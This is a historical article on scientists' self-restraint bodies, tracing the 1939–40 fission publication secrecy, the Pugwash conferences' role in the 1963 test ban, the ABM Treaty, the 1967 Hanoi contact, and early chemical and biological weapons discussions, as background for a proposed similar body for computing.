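# A Pugwash for computing: proposals for a scientific-responsibility body and what such bodies have achieved

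## What restraint in research means: the fission papers of 1939 and 1940

A scientific-responsibility body is an organisation, or a regular meeting, through which scientists try to limit the harm their field can do. The best known is the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, which since 1957 have brought scientists from rival states together in private to reduce the danger from nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Computer scientists and others have repeatedly proposed or founded similar bodies for computing, most recently for artificial intelligence.

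Bodies of this kind do different jobs. Some only hold private discussions, which are usually called Track II diplomacy when the participants come from rival states and hope to inform their governments. Others advise governments directly or write a professional code. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize, wanted science graduates to take a pledge modelled on the doctors' Hippocratic oath. In *The social conscience of scientists*, Rotblat (1999) also asked national academies to set up committees to examine proposed research for long-term harm. Prepublication review comes later, when someone other than the authors checks the finished manuscript for possible harm. A moratorium is an agreed temporary halt to a defined kind of research. Collective refusal to work goes furthest. Rotblat cites the physicist Hans Bethe, who called on scientists in every country to stop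 developing and making nuclear weapons.

All of these aim at restraint, which means choosing to forgo, delay or limit pursuing, publishing, releasing or deploying a piece of work because of the harm it could do. These are four separate choices, and different people often make them. A laboratory decides what to study and publish. Releasing something means giving other people a working tool or material, and deploying it means using it. Scientists can hold back at one of these points and move quickly at the next, as the atomic physicists more or less did.

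Whether a body changed anything comes down to four questions:

1. Did it ask for a specific change?
2. Did researchers make that change?
3. Would they have made it anyway?
4. Did others do the work instead?

The last of these concerns substitution, where one researcher holds back and another does the same work. Nuclear physics around the outbreak of the Second World War offers an unusually well-documented test of all four, because physicists tried the same kind of restraint twice within about a year. The first attempt, made in peacetime in 1939, failed, but the second worked in 1940, after the war had begun in Europe.

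### Szilard's request and Joliot's refusal

In January 1939 physicists were learning that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron strikes it. If each split released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split further nuclei in a chain reaction, which might be used in a power station or a bomb. Work that can serve both harmless and harmful ends is called dual use. Leo Szilard, an unemployed Hungarian refugee in New York, had been worrying about chain reactions since 1933. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Weart used the participants' papers to reconstruct what Szilard did next.

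On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris he believed was working on fission. He suggested tentatively that physicists might need to keep results out of print, and said he would send a cable if they agreed on any steps. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, also wrote to Joliot. He described his own fission work and did not mention secrecy. No cable came in the following weeks, and in March Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

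The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and had just sent their papers to the *Physical Review*. Szilard and another Hungarian, Edward Teller, pressed for secrecy. Fermi, who had answered "Nuts!" when Szilard first approached him, deferred to the majority and asked the journal to wait. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré and a friend of Halban's, cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would submit papers as usual to establish the date of their discoveries, but journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised support. A group in Washington agreed to withhold its papers, and so did Niels Bohr, although he doubted that secrecy could work.

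Joliot's group replied that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late", because an American news service had already reported neutrons from fission. Szilard answered that the report concerned a harmless side effect. Joliot then cabled that he would publish. Weart lists several motives for the refusal. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of science. His group feared that rivals would eclipse it and that it would then struggle to raise money for work on nuclear power. The French also couldn't quite believe in a worldwide pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. They expected manuscripts to leak to Germany anyway. They thought a bomb was many years off, although in May they filed a patent that outlined one, as Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) point out in *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?*.

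On 22 April *Nature* printed the second French paper, which put the yield at three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). The paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. George Thomson decided to warn the British government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Weart concludes that the paper set off officially supported research in both countries. Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* describes the early German effort as a scholars' committee with little government support, which all but collapsed when the army drafted many of its physicists that summer.

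Szilard had asked for something specific, and most of the people he reached agreed. He caused the delay at Columbia, where Fermi would otherwise have published immediately. The effort failed because the French published. Weart found that they were the only other group in the world carrying out this experiment, but they had wrongly assumed that laboratories everywhere were chasing the same result and that staying silent would only give away the credit. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have persuaded them to hold back. It is less clear how much time a pact would have gained. According to *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a history of reactions to the discovery, it was common knowledge in 1939 that a bomb had come closer.

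### The papers that stayed out of print

After war broke out in September 1939, physicists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but those in the United States continued almost as before. When Szilard raised secrecy with the US government's uranium committee in April 1940, the only response was an admiral's suggestion that the physicists censor themselves.

By then he had started. The first four papers below come from Weart's account and the last from that of Popp and colleagues.

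| Paper | Date | How it stayed out of print |
|---|---|---|
| Szilard's calculations for a nuclear reactor | February 1940 | Szilard asked the *Physical Review* to delay it |
| Herbert Anderson's doctoral thesis on neutron absorption in uranium | April 1940 | Szilard persuaded him, with the thesis already in proof |
| Anderson and Fermi's measurement of neutron absorption in carbon | Spring 1940 | George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, asked Fermi to keep it secret |
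| Louis Turner's paper on a new fissionable element, later named plutonium | May 1940 | Szilard persuaded Turner to ask for a delay |
| Glenn Seaborg and colleagues' report of the first plutonium sample | January 1941 | It remained unpublished until 1946 |

One paper was still published, a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley in the *Physical Review* of 15 June 1940. It covered the first step of the process that Turner had predicted, but McMillan and Abelson had not connected their work with fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested, and the protests helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who was already trying to set up something more systematic.

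Breit had proposed a censorship committee at a meeting of the National Research Council, an arm of the US National Academy of Sciences. The official American history of the bomb project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, dates the proposal to April 1940, while Weart puts Breit's efforts around the start of June. The council set up a committee for every field of military interest, with a subcommittee on uranium under Breit. Breit recalled in an American Institute of Physics (AIP) interview, *Gregory Breit* (1975), that some members were sceptical and that he described the subcommittee's subject as isotopes to avoid mentioning uranium. He also left Szilard off his list of advisers because of a prejudice against him.

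When an editor doubted whether a fission paper should appear, he sent it to Breit, who usually circulated it among the other five members of the subcommittee and told the editor what they had decided. Harmless papers went to print, while the rest went only to a limited circle of researchers. Breit told editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Although the scheme had no legal force, the *Smyth Report* calls it very successful and congratulates American scientists on their complete cooperation.

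Breit asked for a specific change and got it. It is harder to say whether the change would have happened anyway. Szilard had persuaded physicists to withhold the most important early papers before the scheme was running, and war work would soon have stopped most American physicists from publishing. Breit's committee probably stopped publication a year or more earlier and closed gaps like the one that had let McMillan and Abelson publish.

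Restraint changed only what physicists published, while their research on fission sped up. The carbon measurement that Fermi kept out of print in spring 1940 went to the White House in May, in a letter urging more support. By November, Columbia had a government contract for $40,000.

### The effect on the German programme

Carbon mattered because a reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Graphite, a form of carbon, was the convenient choice, and the alternative, heavy water, was very scarce. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg measured high absorption in graphite, and the German project settled on heavy water, of which it never had enough. Weart inferred that if Fermi had published his low absorption figure, it could have led the Germans to take a different approach and conceivably changed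 the course of the war.

Later work has badly weakened that inference. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, recalculated the wartime measurements with modern values. Bothe's graphite, the purest that German industry made in quantity, contained about seven parts per million of boron, which strongly absorbs neutrons. Every graphite Fermi considered contained less. The Americans succeeded because they found an exceptionally pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania in the winter of 1941–42. Germany had stopped receiving American petroleum coke in January 1940 and was severely short of coke for steelmaking.

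The Germans also learned of the boron impurity without Fermi's help, when Wilhelm Hanle in Göttingen reported it in April 1941. In its February 1942 review, the army acknowledged the impurity but still rejected carbon because it considered a purer grade practically impossible to make. Fermi's secret figure of 3.0 millibarns (a measure of how readily a nucleus captures a neutron) matched what Werner Heisenberg had already predicted for the German army. Park and colleagues think Fermi got it by mistake, since his commercial graphite should have given a higher reading. Publication in 1940 might still have prompted the Germans to search for pure carbon earlier, before the army lost patience, but it would not have given them the coke to make it.

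The plutonium papers also suggest that secrecy was at most a small part of why Germany did not build a bomb. German physicists learned from McMillan and Abelson's letter that a long-lived element 94, plutonium, forms in irradiated uranium. Popp and colleagues argue that anyone who knew the published theory of fission could then have inferred that it would work as bomb material, which was the main point of Turner's withheld paper. Yet Germany lacked a cyclotron, the particle accelerator needed to make even a trace for study, and none of its physicists worked out a realistic design for a bomb. Popp and colleagues argue that Germany never began a bomb programme, though historians dispute how hard its physicists tried.

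Secrecy hindered the Allies too. Halban and Kowarski's team, which was committed to heavy water, escaped to England in 1940, and Weart notes that the British then followed them in regarding carbon as an unlikely choice of moderator.

### Flerov's inference

Withholding backfired most clearly in the Soviet Union. Georgy Flerov, a co-discoverer of spontaneous fission (the splitting of uranium without a neutron to trigger it), was a Red Army lieutenant in 1942 when he came across recent foreign journals. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, an anniversary note, he noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had vanished. He concluded that Western physicists were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging that Soviet research resume. The bookseller's blog JF Ptak Science Books quotes the physicist Herbert York's record of a Soviet colleague,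 Igor Golovin, who said that the complete lack of American response to the discovery of spontaneous fission also helped convince the Soviets that a bomb was under way.

An attentive reader could learn of the censorship from the press. During the war, TIME reported that the National Academy had announced "voluntary censorship" of scientific publications and that the *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one.

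Flerov's letter was one of several things that prompted the Soviet programme. *Bomb Geographies*, by Högselius and Klüppelberg, describes how Soviet intelligence reported on the British and American efforts from 1941. The Wilson Center, which publishes translated Soviet documents, credits both the spies and Stalin's own scientists with prompting the small programme he began in late 1942 or early 1943. Secrecy could hide a measurement for a while, but any good laboratory could arrive at the idea of a bomb. According to the Wilson Center, two physicists at the Ukrainian Institute of Physics and Technology described a bomb and proposed building an arsenal without knowing of the secret Western work.

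### Why agreement came in 1940

Much the same community accepted Breit's plan fourteen months after Szilard's collapsed, mostly because of the war. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed any such procedure, but that the country was now "essentially on a war basis". As he wrote, German troops were pursuing what remained of the French army. The war also reduced the number of countries that had to agree. In 1939 Szilard needed the physicists in Paris to cooperate, and a refusal there was enough to defeat his plan. By mid-1940 the British and French had already stopped publishing on fission, so Breit had to persuade only Americans, who all had the same enemy in mind.

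The small size of the field also made restraint easier. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and nearly every important American physics paper passed through the office of one editor, John Tate of the *Physical Review*. Policy writers would call Tate a gatekeeper, a person or body able to stop a project, paper or product. With his cooperation and that of a few other editors, six people could run the fission review by post.

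The chief objection to withholding papers was the loss of credit. Szilard had worried that silence was too much to expect of physicists who had yet to make a name, and had suggested supplementing their salaries from a special fund. Breit instead offered to preserve the dates of their papers and acknowledge the work later. His committee soon had little to review because so many physicists had gone into war work.

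## Pugwash and nuclear weapons, 1955 to today

Three of the physicists who had argued in 1939 over whether to publish fission papers later helped found Pugwash. Frédéric Joliot, usually known by then as Joliot-Curie, headed a Communist-led federation of scientists and worked with the philosopher Bertrand Russell on the founding text. Leo Szilard and Victor Weisskopf attended the first meeting. Withholding results was no longer much use, because the United States and the Soviet Union already had hydrogen bombs and Britain was building one. The founders tried to persuade governments instead.

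### From the manifesto to Nova Scotia

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb tested in the Pacific was far more powerful than its designers had expected. Radioactive fallout landed on a Japanese fishing boat outside the exclusion zone. The crew developed radiation sickness and one man died. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) describes how the accident made people around the world worry about fallout and led scientists to dispute official claims that it was harmless.

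Bertrand Russell issued his manifesto in London on 9 July 1955. Albert Einstein and nine others signed it with him, and ten of the eleven had won a Nobel Prize or later would. *History and impact of the Pugwash movement* (Calogero, 2014) reprints the text. The signatories warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. They called on scientists to meet and assess the danger, but did not ask them to stop designing weapons. They welcomed a ban on the bombs as a first step because it would lessen the fear of surprise attack, though they expected each side to start making hydrogen bombs as soon as war broke out. In a draft resolution, they urged governments to admit publicly that a world war could not serve their purposes.

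Two years later the steel magnate Cyrus Eaton hosted and paid for a conference at his estate in Pugwash, a fishing village in Nova Scotia. The participants are usually described as 22 scientists from ten countries, although Calogero's list includes a Harvard Law School professor. Seven participants came from the United States and three each from Japan and the Soviet Union. They agreed on three aims: to influence governments, give scientists a channel of communication and educate the public.

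### How the conferences worked

A Continuing Committee of five ran Pugwash between meetings. Its first members were Russell, Joseph Rotblat and Cecil Powell from Britain, Eugene Rabinowitch from the United States and Dmitri Skobeltsyn from the Soviet Union. In 1958 it grew to nine, with three from each of those countries. The committee met two or three times a year, mostly in London. It chose the place and subjects of every conference and invited all the participants. Rotblat, who was secretary-general until 1973, held the only permanent seat.

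The committee invited people as private persons, so in principle nobody spoke for a government. A conference usually lasted three to five days. Participants discussed papers some of them had written, then debated current issues, sometimes angrily. Attendance rose from 22 in 1957 to 175 in London in 1962. In 1964 the committee added small study groups to examine particular subjects more closely, including one group on European security and one on biological weapons. Calogero, a physicist who was secretary-general from 1989 to 1997, says that later conferences had about a hundred people, workshops had 20 to 40, and consultations had even fewer.

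The sessions were private, but few were secret. Participants could tell their governments or the public what had been discussed, as long as they did not say who had said what. An official adviser could therefore try out an idea that his government had not approved. Each conference also issued a public statement of its findings and recommendations. From 1959 the committee also published a quarterly newsletter, which it sent free to participants and heads of state.

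Ideas mostly reached governments through the participants' other jobs. Solly Zuckerman, a senior British defence adviser, wrote a report for the Ministry of Defence in September 1961 that survives among Rotblat's Pugwash papers. In 1995 the Pugwash office in London attributed the conferences' influence to the stature of participants who advised governments, ran academies or had held high office (quoted in Gottstein and Matz, 2007, *Political problems facing governments in using scientific advice*). Rotblat was more modest in 1967, calling Pugwash a channel in which ideas "could be ventilated before they were taken up officially".

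Eaton paid for the first, second and fifth conferences. He liked sweeping appeals for peace and disarmament, while the scientists preferred quieter statements on narrower questions. Many Americans also thought he was pro-Soviet, and the committee broke with him to protect its reputation for neutrality. An Austrian foundation covered most of the cost of two conferences in Austria in 1958 and 1959. During the 1960s the science academy of the host country paid, which gave Pugwash some stability but brought it closer to governments. Money was tight, so the committee held conferences alongside large scientific meetings to save on fares.

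### How freely the participants could speak

Pugwash invited people as individuals, but Communist governments decided who could attend. *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019) reviews historical studies covering six countries. The Soviet authorities controlled who travelled from the Eastern bloc and judged whether the topics were suitable. The Chinese Communist Party chose delegates more for their politics than for their scientific knowledge, told them beforehand what line to take, and questioned them when they came home. China stopped attending in 1964, the year of its first nuclear test.

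In 1969 Czechoslovak scientists begged the Continuing Committee not to discuss the Soviet invasion of their country. The committee refused, and the Czechoslovak group's participation ended.

Western participants had more freedom, but they weren't the independent critics that Pugwash's rules implied. In the early 1960s the US State Department forbade some official arms control advisers to pursue bilateral contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash. John Krige, one of the reviewers in the forum, gives the example of Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, who could be counted on to present official Washington's views without being told what to say.

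These ties also made the conferences useful. A Soviet physicist with no standing at home would have had nobody to report to, though he might have spoken more frankly. But the ties made Pugwash an easy target. Staff of the US Senate's Internal Security Subcommittee published an analysis of the conferences in 1961. The harshest American critics called Pugwash a Communist front, while Soviet hawks thought it served Western imperialism.

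### Sealed seismic stations and the 1963 test ban

By 1962 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating a ban on nuclear tests for about four years. They could detect explosions in the atmosphere from a distance, but a small underground test could look like an earthquake. The Western governments wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites, but the Soviet government regarded inspectors as spies.

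At the London conference in September 1962, American and Soviet participants suggested placing sealed, automatic seismic stations on the territory of the nuclear powers and later sending the records to outside experts for analysis. The records would have helped experts distinguish earthquakes from explosions more reliably, so the two sides could have managed with fewer inspections.

Nikita Khrushchev took up the idea within three months. In a letter to Kennedy on 19 December, he offered to allow three automatic stations on Soviet soil and two or three inspections a year. The Americans had been asking for eight to ten and later came down to seven, but neither side would move further.

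The short interval between the conference and Khrushchev's letter is good evidence that Pugwash helped bring a concrete proposal into the negotiations. But the treaty that the three governments signed in August 1963 did not include the proposal. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Because it left out underground tests, the governments no longer had to agree on stations or inspectors.

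Other pressures explain the treaty at least as well. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both leaders, and the public in many countries was angry about fallout. Krige points out that even the State Department's short history of the treaty traces its origins to public attention to fallout, and he suggests that historians looking for Pugwash's influence should start there. Kraft and colleagues describe the early conferences as an important forum where scientists shared data on the dangers of radiation, so Pugwash may have contributed to the treaty through public opinion as well as through the stations. But Rotblat had been warning the British public about fallout for several years before the first conference, and Russell also led a mass movement, the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament. Both would almost certainly have kept campaigning without Pugwash.

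The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but it had much less effect on weapons laboratories, which moved their tests underground. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more nuclear tests after 1963 than before.

### Missile defence and the 1972 treaty

The argument against systems that shoot down incoming missiles starts from deterrence, the idea that neither side will attack as long as the other could still retaliate. If one country had a defence that couldn't stop a full attack but could stop the few missiles an enemy had left after being struck first, it might be tempted to strike first in a crisis. Its rival, expecting this, would build more missiles to overwhelm the defence. Both countries would end up with larger arsenals and stronger reasons to fire early.

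Two Americans, the engineer Jack Ruina and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race at the Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in early 1964. According to Evangelista, the Soviet participants did not at first accept the logic of mutual deterrence, and the Americans worked hard to persuade them that both sides should limit or ban missile defences. He cites a 1992 article by the political scientist Emanuel Adler, who traced how the idea of arms control took shape among American experts and spread abroad. The discussion continued at later conferences and in a smaller study group of American and Soviet scientists.

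The Soviet leadership took longer to convince. When the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, made the same argument to Premier Alexei Kosygin in June 1967, Kosygin rejected it indignantly. In May 1972, the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each side to two defence sites, with a hundred interceptors at each.

Evangelista has the best evidence that Pugwash contributed to this change. For his 1999 book *Unarmed Forces*, he worked in the Moscow archives of the Academy of Sciences, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the Foreign Ministry. He found one draft report from September 1972 particularly valuable. In it, Mikhail Millionshchikov, the head of the Soviet Pugwash group, described what the movement had achieved in fifteen years. The report shows how he explained Pugwash's usefulness to his superiors. But he wrote it four months after the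 treaty was signed, to justify continued government support, so he had good reason to claim some of the credit.

Soviet leaders also had many other reasons to sign. Defences were expensive and might not work, and the Americans would probably have pulled ahead in a race to build them. Soviet leaders also heard the argument against defences through official channels, including at McNamara's meeting with Kosygin. American policy was unsettled too. In 1969 the US Senate split evenly on whether to stop the country's own missile defence system, and the vice president broke the tie.

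Pugwash probably made Soviet scientists familiar with the argument years before their government accepted it. When Soviet leaders wanted a treaty, whatever their reasons, they had advisers who could explain why limiting a defensive weapon made sense. It is much harder to show that they would have refused to sign without those advisers. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew.

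### The contact with Hanoi in 1967

The third episode had little to do with science. In June 1967 Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor and occasional government consultant, attended a Pugwash meeting in Paris where participants discussed how to end the Vietnam War. One of them, the French microbiologist Herbert Marcovitch, offered to carry a message to North Vietnam. He brought in Raymond Aubrac, a former leader of the French Resistance who wasn't a Pugwash regular but knew Ho Chi Minh, the North Vietnamese president. Ho had stayed at Aubrac's house in 1946 and become a family friend.

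The two Frenchmen flew to Hanoi in July and met Ho and his prime minister, Pham Van Dong. Dong told them that talks could follow if the Americans stopped bombing the North. Kissinger passed this on to Washington. In August President Lyndon Johnson authorised a reply offering to stop the bombing on the understanding that productive talks would promptly follow. But American aircraft were attacking targets in and around Hanoi at the same time, and North Vietnam refused to let the Frenchmen return. They passed messages through North Vietnam's representative in Paris until October, when the exchange ended without result.

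The US government recorded this channel in detail under the code name Pennsylvania, so there is little doubt that it existed. Johnson also made almost the same offer in a public speech in San Antonio in September. Of the three episodes, this one has the clearest documentary record linking a Pugwash meeting to a head of government.

The contact with Hanoi also achieved the least. Formal talks opened in Paris only in May 1968, after the Communists' Tet offensive had turned much of American opinion against the war and Johnson had cut back the bombing. Those events are enough to explain the talks without Pugwash. At best, the contact gave both sides an early draft of terms, but several other intermediaries had been carrying proposals between Washington and Hanoi, and the two governments failed to agree mostly because they wanted incompatible things.

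The episode does show what a private meeting can offer. Aubrac's friendship with Ho was useful only because someone at the meeting knew about it and someone else could telephone the State Department. According to Kraft and colleagues, Kissinger later acknowledged Pugwash's work, as did other senior politicians.

### How much credit historians give Pugwash

The most generous claims come from Pugwash's own members. Calogero credits it with a significant contribution to most arms control treaties and "perhaps most of all, the end of the Cold War". He concedes that these achievements are "hard to document in any specific manner", but thinks they are also hard to deny, given who took part. The participants' connections also make Pugwash's own influence harder to isolate, because people like Wiesner and Millionshchikov would have advised their governments without attending a conference. Historians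 need to know what they learned from one another at the conferences that they would not have learned otherwise.

Evangelista comes closest to answering this. He credits Pugwash with helping to prepare both the ABM Treaty and the 1987 treaty that abolished intermediate-range nuclear missiles. He explains this influence by how the Soviet state worked. Outsiders had great difficulty getting an idea into such a closed and centralised system, but a leader who adopted the idea could act on it with little opposition. A few trusted scientists who had met Americans at conferences could therefore matter a great deal if the leadership was willing to listen. This also explains why the same scientists had much more success under some Soviet leaders than others, and it means their influence depended heavily on politics that Pugwash did not control.

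Kraft and colleagues are more cautious, concluding that Pugwash arguably influenced the climate of opinion in which governments make policy and may have influenced policy directly. Many of the documents that could settle the matter are still classified, and informal conversations leave few records. Lodovica Clavarino, another reviewer in the Evangelista and colleagues forum, notes that the six country studies did not fully address impact, "perhaps wisely". A second collection, *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020), focuses on how hard it was for the scientists to reach across the blocs and to influence governments at all.

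Paul Rubinson, who wrote that collection's chapter on American anti-communism, makes a different criticism elsewhere. He argues that the US government tolerated scientists' technical objections to nuclear weapons but dismissed their moral objections as emotional and unscientific. Many scientists so limited themselves to technical proposals, which gained them a hearing but meant giving up the moral argument that had brought them into politics.

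In the 1960s, the American and Soviet participants based their discussions on nuclear deterrence. Japanese physicists in Pugwash objected that relying on nuclear weapons to prevent war betrayed the Russell-Einstein Manifesto. The ABM Treaty illustrates their complaint, since the case for it assumed that each side would keep enough missiles to destroy the other.

Critics on the right have objected that Pugwash was too effective, or at least that it helped the wrong side. Some have described Western arms control campaigners as unwitting assets of Soviet foreign policy. Kraft and colleagues reply that Soviet attempts to influence Western debates are well documented, but their effect on policy is far from clear. Mark Kramer, who edits the journal that published the six country studies, called the goal of a world without nuclear weapons "deeply misguided". If deterrence kept the peace, Pugwash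 would have made the world more dangerous by achieving abolition. Krige adds that many weapons designers also believed they were preventing a war, so scientists who opposed the bomb were not the only ones acting out of social responsibility.

Pugwash's effect is particularly hard to isolate in the 1980s, because by then American and Soviet scientists were also meeting elsewhere. Gottstein's *Scientific Culture and Its Role in International Negotiations* describes a committee on arms control that the US National Academy of Sciences set up in 1980. The Soviet academy created a counterpart, and the two committees met twice a year and reported to their governments. The American committee's rules were stricter than Pugwash's and barred agreements, joint declarations and publicity. Any Soviet advisers who changed their minds about missiles in those years could have done so in either setting.

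Evidence of Pugwash's influence has been weaker since the Cold War ended. Pugwash turned to the complete elimination of nuclear weapons. The Canberra Commission argued for abolition in 1996, and Rotblat called the commission a direct outcome of Pugwash's work, but none of the established nuclear powers followed the commission's advice. More recent meetings have dealt with the Middle East, the Korean peninsula and relations between India and Pakistan. Gottstein and Matz credit Pugwash with helping to prepare five arms control treaties between 1963 and 1993, but find it hard to say whether its later meetings have affected government decisions. *Pugwash in the 21st Century* describes Pugwash's impact on world politics as modest for an organisation with its reputation.

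### Whether weapons scientists changed their work

The world's nuclear arsenals grew from roughly 6,000 warheads in 1957 to more than 60,000 by the mid-1980s. Such a large increase makes it very unlikely that the Pugwash conferences slowed the weapons laboratories much, although arsenals might have grown even larger without Pugwash, and the superpowers did avoid a nuclear war.

Pugwash did not really try to change what scientists worked on. None of the three aims agreed in 1957 dealt with this. Its Vienna Declaration of 1958 had a section on the responsibilities of scientists, but it came last of seven, after sections on ending wars and the arms race. One practical reason was that Pugwash wanted participants whom governments trusted, and some of those people had built weapons or advised on them. If Pugwash had demanded that they stop, it would probably have lost its access to governments.

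The clearest refusals came from outside the organisation. Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, in late 1944 after learning that Germany was not close to a bomb. Hansen (2015), in the *Working Group 8 Report* of a Pugwash conference in Nagasaki, calls him the only scientist to leave on ethical grounds. His departure is a simple case of substitution, since his colleagues finished the bomb without him the following summer.

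In April 1957, three months before the first Pugwash conference, eighteen eminent German scientists declared that they would not take part in any work on nuclear weapons. Their declaration infuriated Chancellor Konrad Adenauer, who wanted tactical nuclear weapons for the West German army. West Germany never built a bomb, but it had already promised its allies in 1954 not to make one on its own territory. The scientists' refusal came too late to explain that promise, though it may have made the promise harder to break.

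Rotblat tried to bring this kind of refusal into Pugwash's work in the 1990s. In his 1995 Nobel lecture, and again in 1999, he repeated Bethe's appeal to scientists to stop weapons work. The appeal was specific, but it could succeed only if nearly everyone complied. There is no sign that it left a weapons programme short of staff, and India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Rotblat also recognised that countries could rebuild their arsenals in a future conflict even if they had dismantled them all, because nobody can erase the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons.

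Rotblat hoped that his graduates' pledge would reach scientists earlier in their careers, and he recommended wording from Student Pugwash in the United States. Graduates promise to consider the ethical implications of their work before they act, and declare, "I will not use my education for any purpose intended to harm human beings". Rotblat thought that nobody who took the pledge could go on to work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. But because the pledge covers only intended harm, Krige's weapons designers, who believed that their bombs prevented wars, could have signed it in good conscience.

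Rotblat wanted universities to teach the ethics of science before asking students to sign the pledge. He expected the pledge to have symbolic value and to make young scientists think, but there was no way to enforce it. The sign-up page for British Pugwash's *The Student / Young Pugwash Oath* shows 53 signatures. Other groups have collected their own, but a list of signatures would not show whether anyone had turned down a job.

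In June 2003 Pugwash held its 286th workshop, on science and ethics, in Paris. In *Paris workshop on Science, Ethics, and Society*, Journé and Reppy (2003) call social responsibility a central issue for Pugwash but note that only a few workshops had dealt with it specifically since 1957. The 31 participants discussed pledges, early warning committees and "preventive arms control", which would mean assessing a weapon during development and stopping it if it threatened international security. That would have required limits on research. Some participants thought such limits possible in defined areas, such as nuclear tests or high-energy beams in space, but the group reached no consensus that military research should be restricted at all.

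The possible uses of basic research are rarely obvious to the scientists doing it. A participant in Paris recalled that during the Vietnam War he had felt uneasy about possible uses of his work only when the FBI came to interview him. The group that met in Nagasaki in 2015 pointed out that Rotblat had faced a much clearer choice, because he knew exactly what he was helping to build. The group looked for models for an international code of conduct and found a non-binding national code in Argentina and a peace pledge by Japanese academic societies, which had kept academics out of military research after the war. It did not draft its own code, but recommended ethics requirements in undergraduate science degrees. It also called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons before any country used them, once again addressing its main request to governments.

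## Pugwash and chemical and biological weapons, 1959 to today

Small standing groups of Pugwash specialists spent decades on the technical problem of how inspectors could check a ban on chemical and biological weapons when industry and medicine need the same materials. A tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and pesticide plants use much of the same chemistry as nerve gas plants. The 1925 Geneva Protocol prohibited countries from using such weapons in war but not from making or storing them.

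Julian Perry Robinson (1998), in *Contribution of the Pugwash movement to the international regime*, gives the fullest account of this work. He argues that Pugwash took part in every stage of building the two treaties that ban these weapons, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. In his view, it put well-informed scientists in touch with officials and maintained those contacts for decades, did research that governments had neglected, and helped make a chemical weapons treaty respectable when many Western officials still mocked the idea.

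Perry Robinson, a British chemist who had worked on Pugwash's chemical and biological weapons projects since 1968, relies mostly on published meeting reports, lists of participants and colleagues' recollections. He counts 645 people from 46 countries who took part between August 1959 and March 1998. These records are good evidence of who met whom and what they discussed, but much weaker evidence of what officials did as a result, because Pugwash's confidentiality rules still bound the participants and governments had released few of their own files. He calls his conclusions "tentative and provisional".

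### The 1959 conference

In August 1959, 26 people spent a week in Nova Scotia discussing chemical and biological weapons at the fifth Pugwash conference. Martin Kaplan, a microbiologist at the World Health Organization, helped plan the meeting and was still leading Pugwash's work on the subject four decades later. According to Perry Robinson, this was the first time since the Cold War began that scientists from East and West with relevant expertise had met to discuss these weapons.

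One Soviet participant, Mikhail Dubinin, was remarkably open about the toxicity of nerve gases. A chemist long associated with his country's preparations for chemical warfare, he estimated that about two milligrams of certain compounds on the skin would kill a person. These were the V agents, a class of nerve gas whose chemical identity Western governments kept classified. The US Army did not publish its own estimates for another twenty years or so.

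*Pugwash International Conference of Scientists* (Thibault, Lwoff and colleagues, 1959), published in *Nature*, contains the participants' joint statement. They asked every country to join the Geneva Protocol and give up any claimed right to retaliate in kind. They also asked governments to end official secrecy in microbiology, toxicology and related research, arguing that secret laboratories make other countries suspect the worst. Szilard had wanted almost the opposite for fission research in 1939. Governments did not end the secrecy, and the participants doubted that anyone could police a ban because they thought inspection would be "incomparably more difficult" for these weapons than for nuclear ones. They proposed no further Pugwash work on the subject.

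### Trial inspections in fourteen laboratories

In 1962 a Pugwash working group concluded that the procedures proposed for eliminating nuclear weapons would also be adequate for chemical and biological ones. Perry Robinson finds this astonishing. He suggests that the biologists needed their own forum, because physicists dominated Pugwash and thought about arms control in terms that suited two superpowers counting missiles, whereas many more countries could afford biological weapons.

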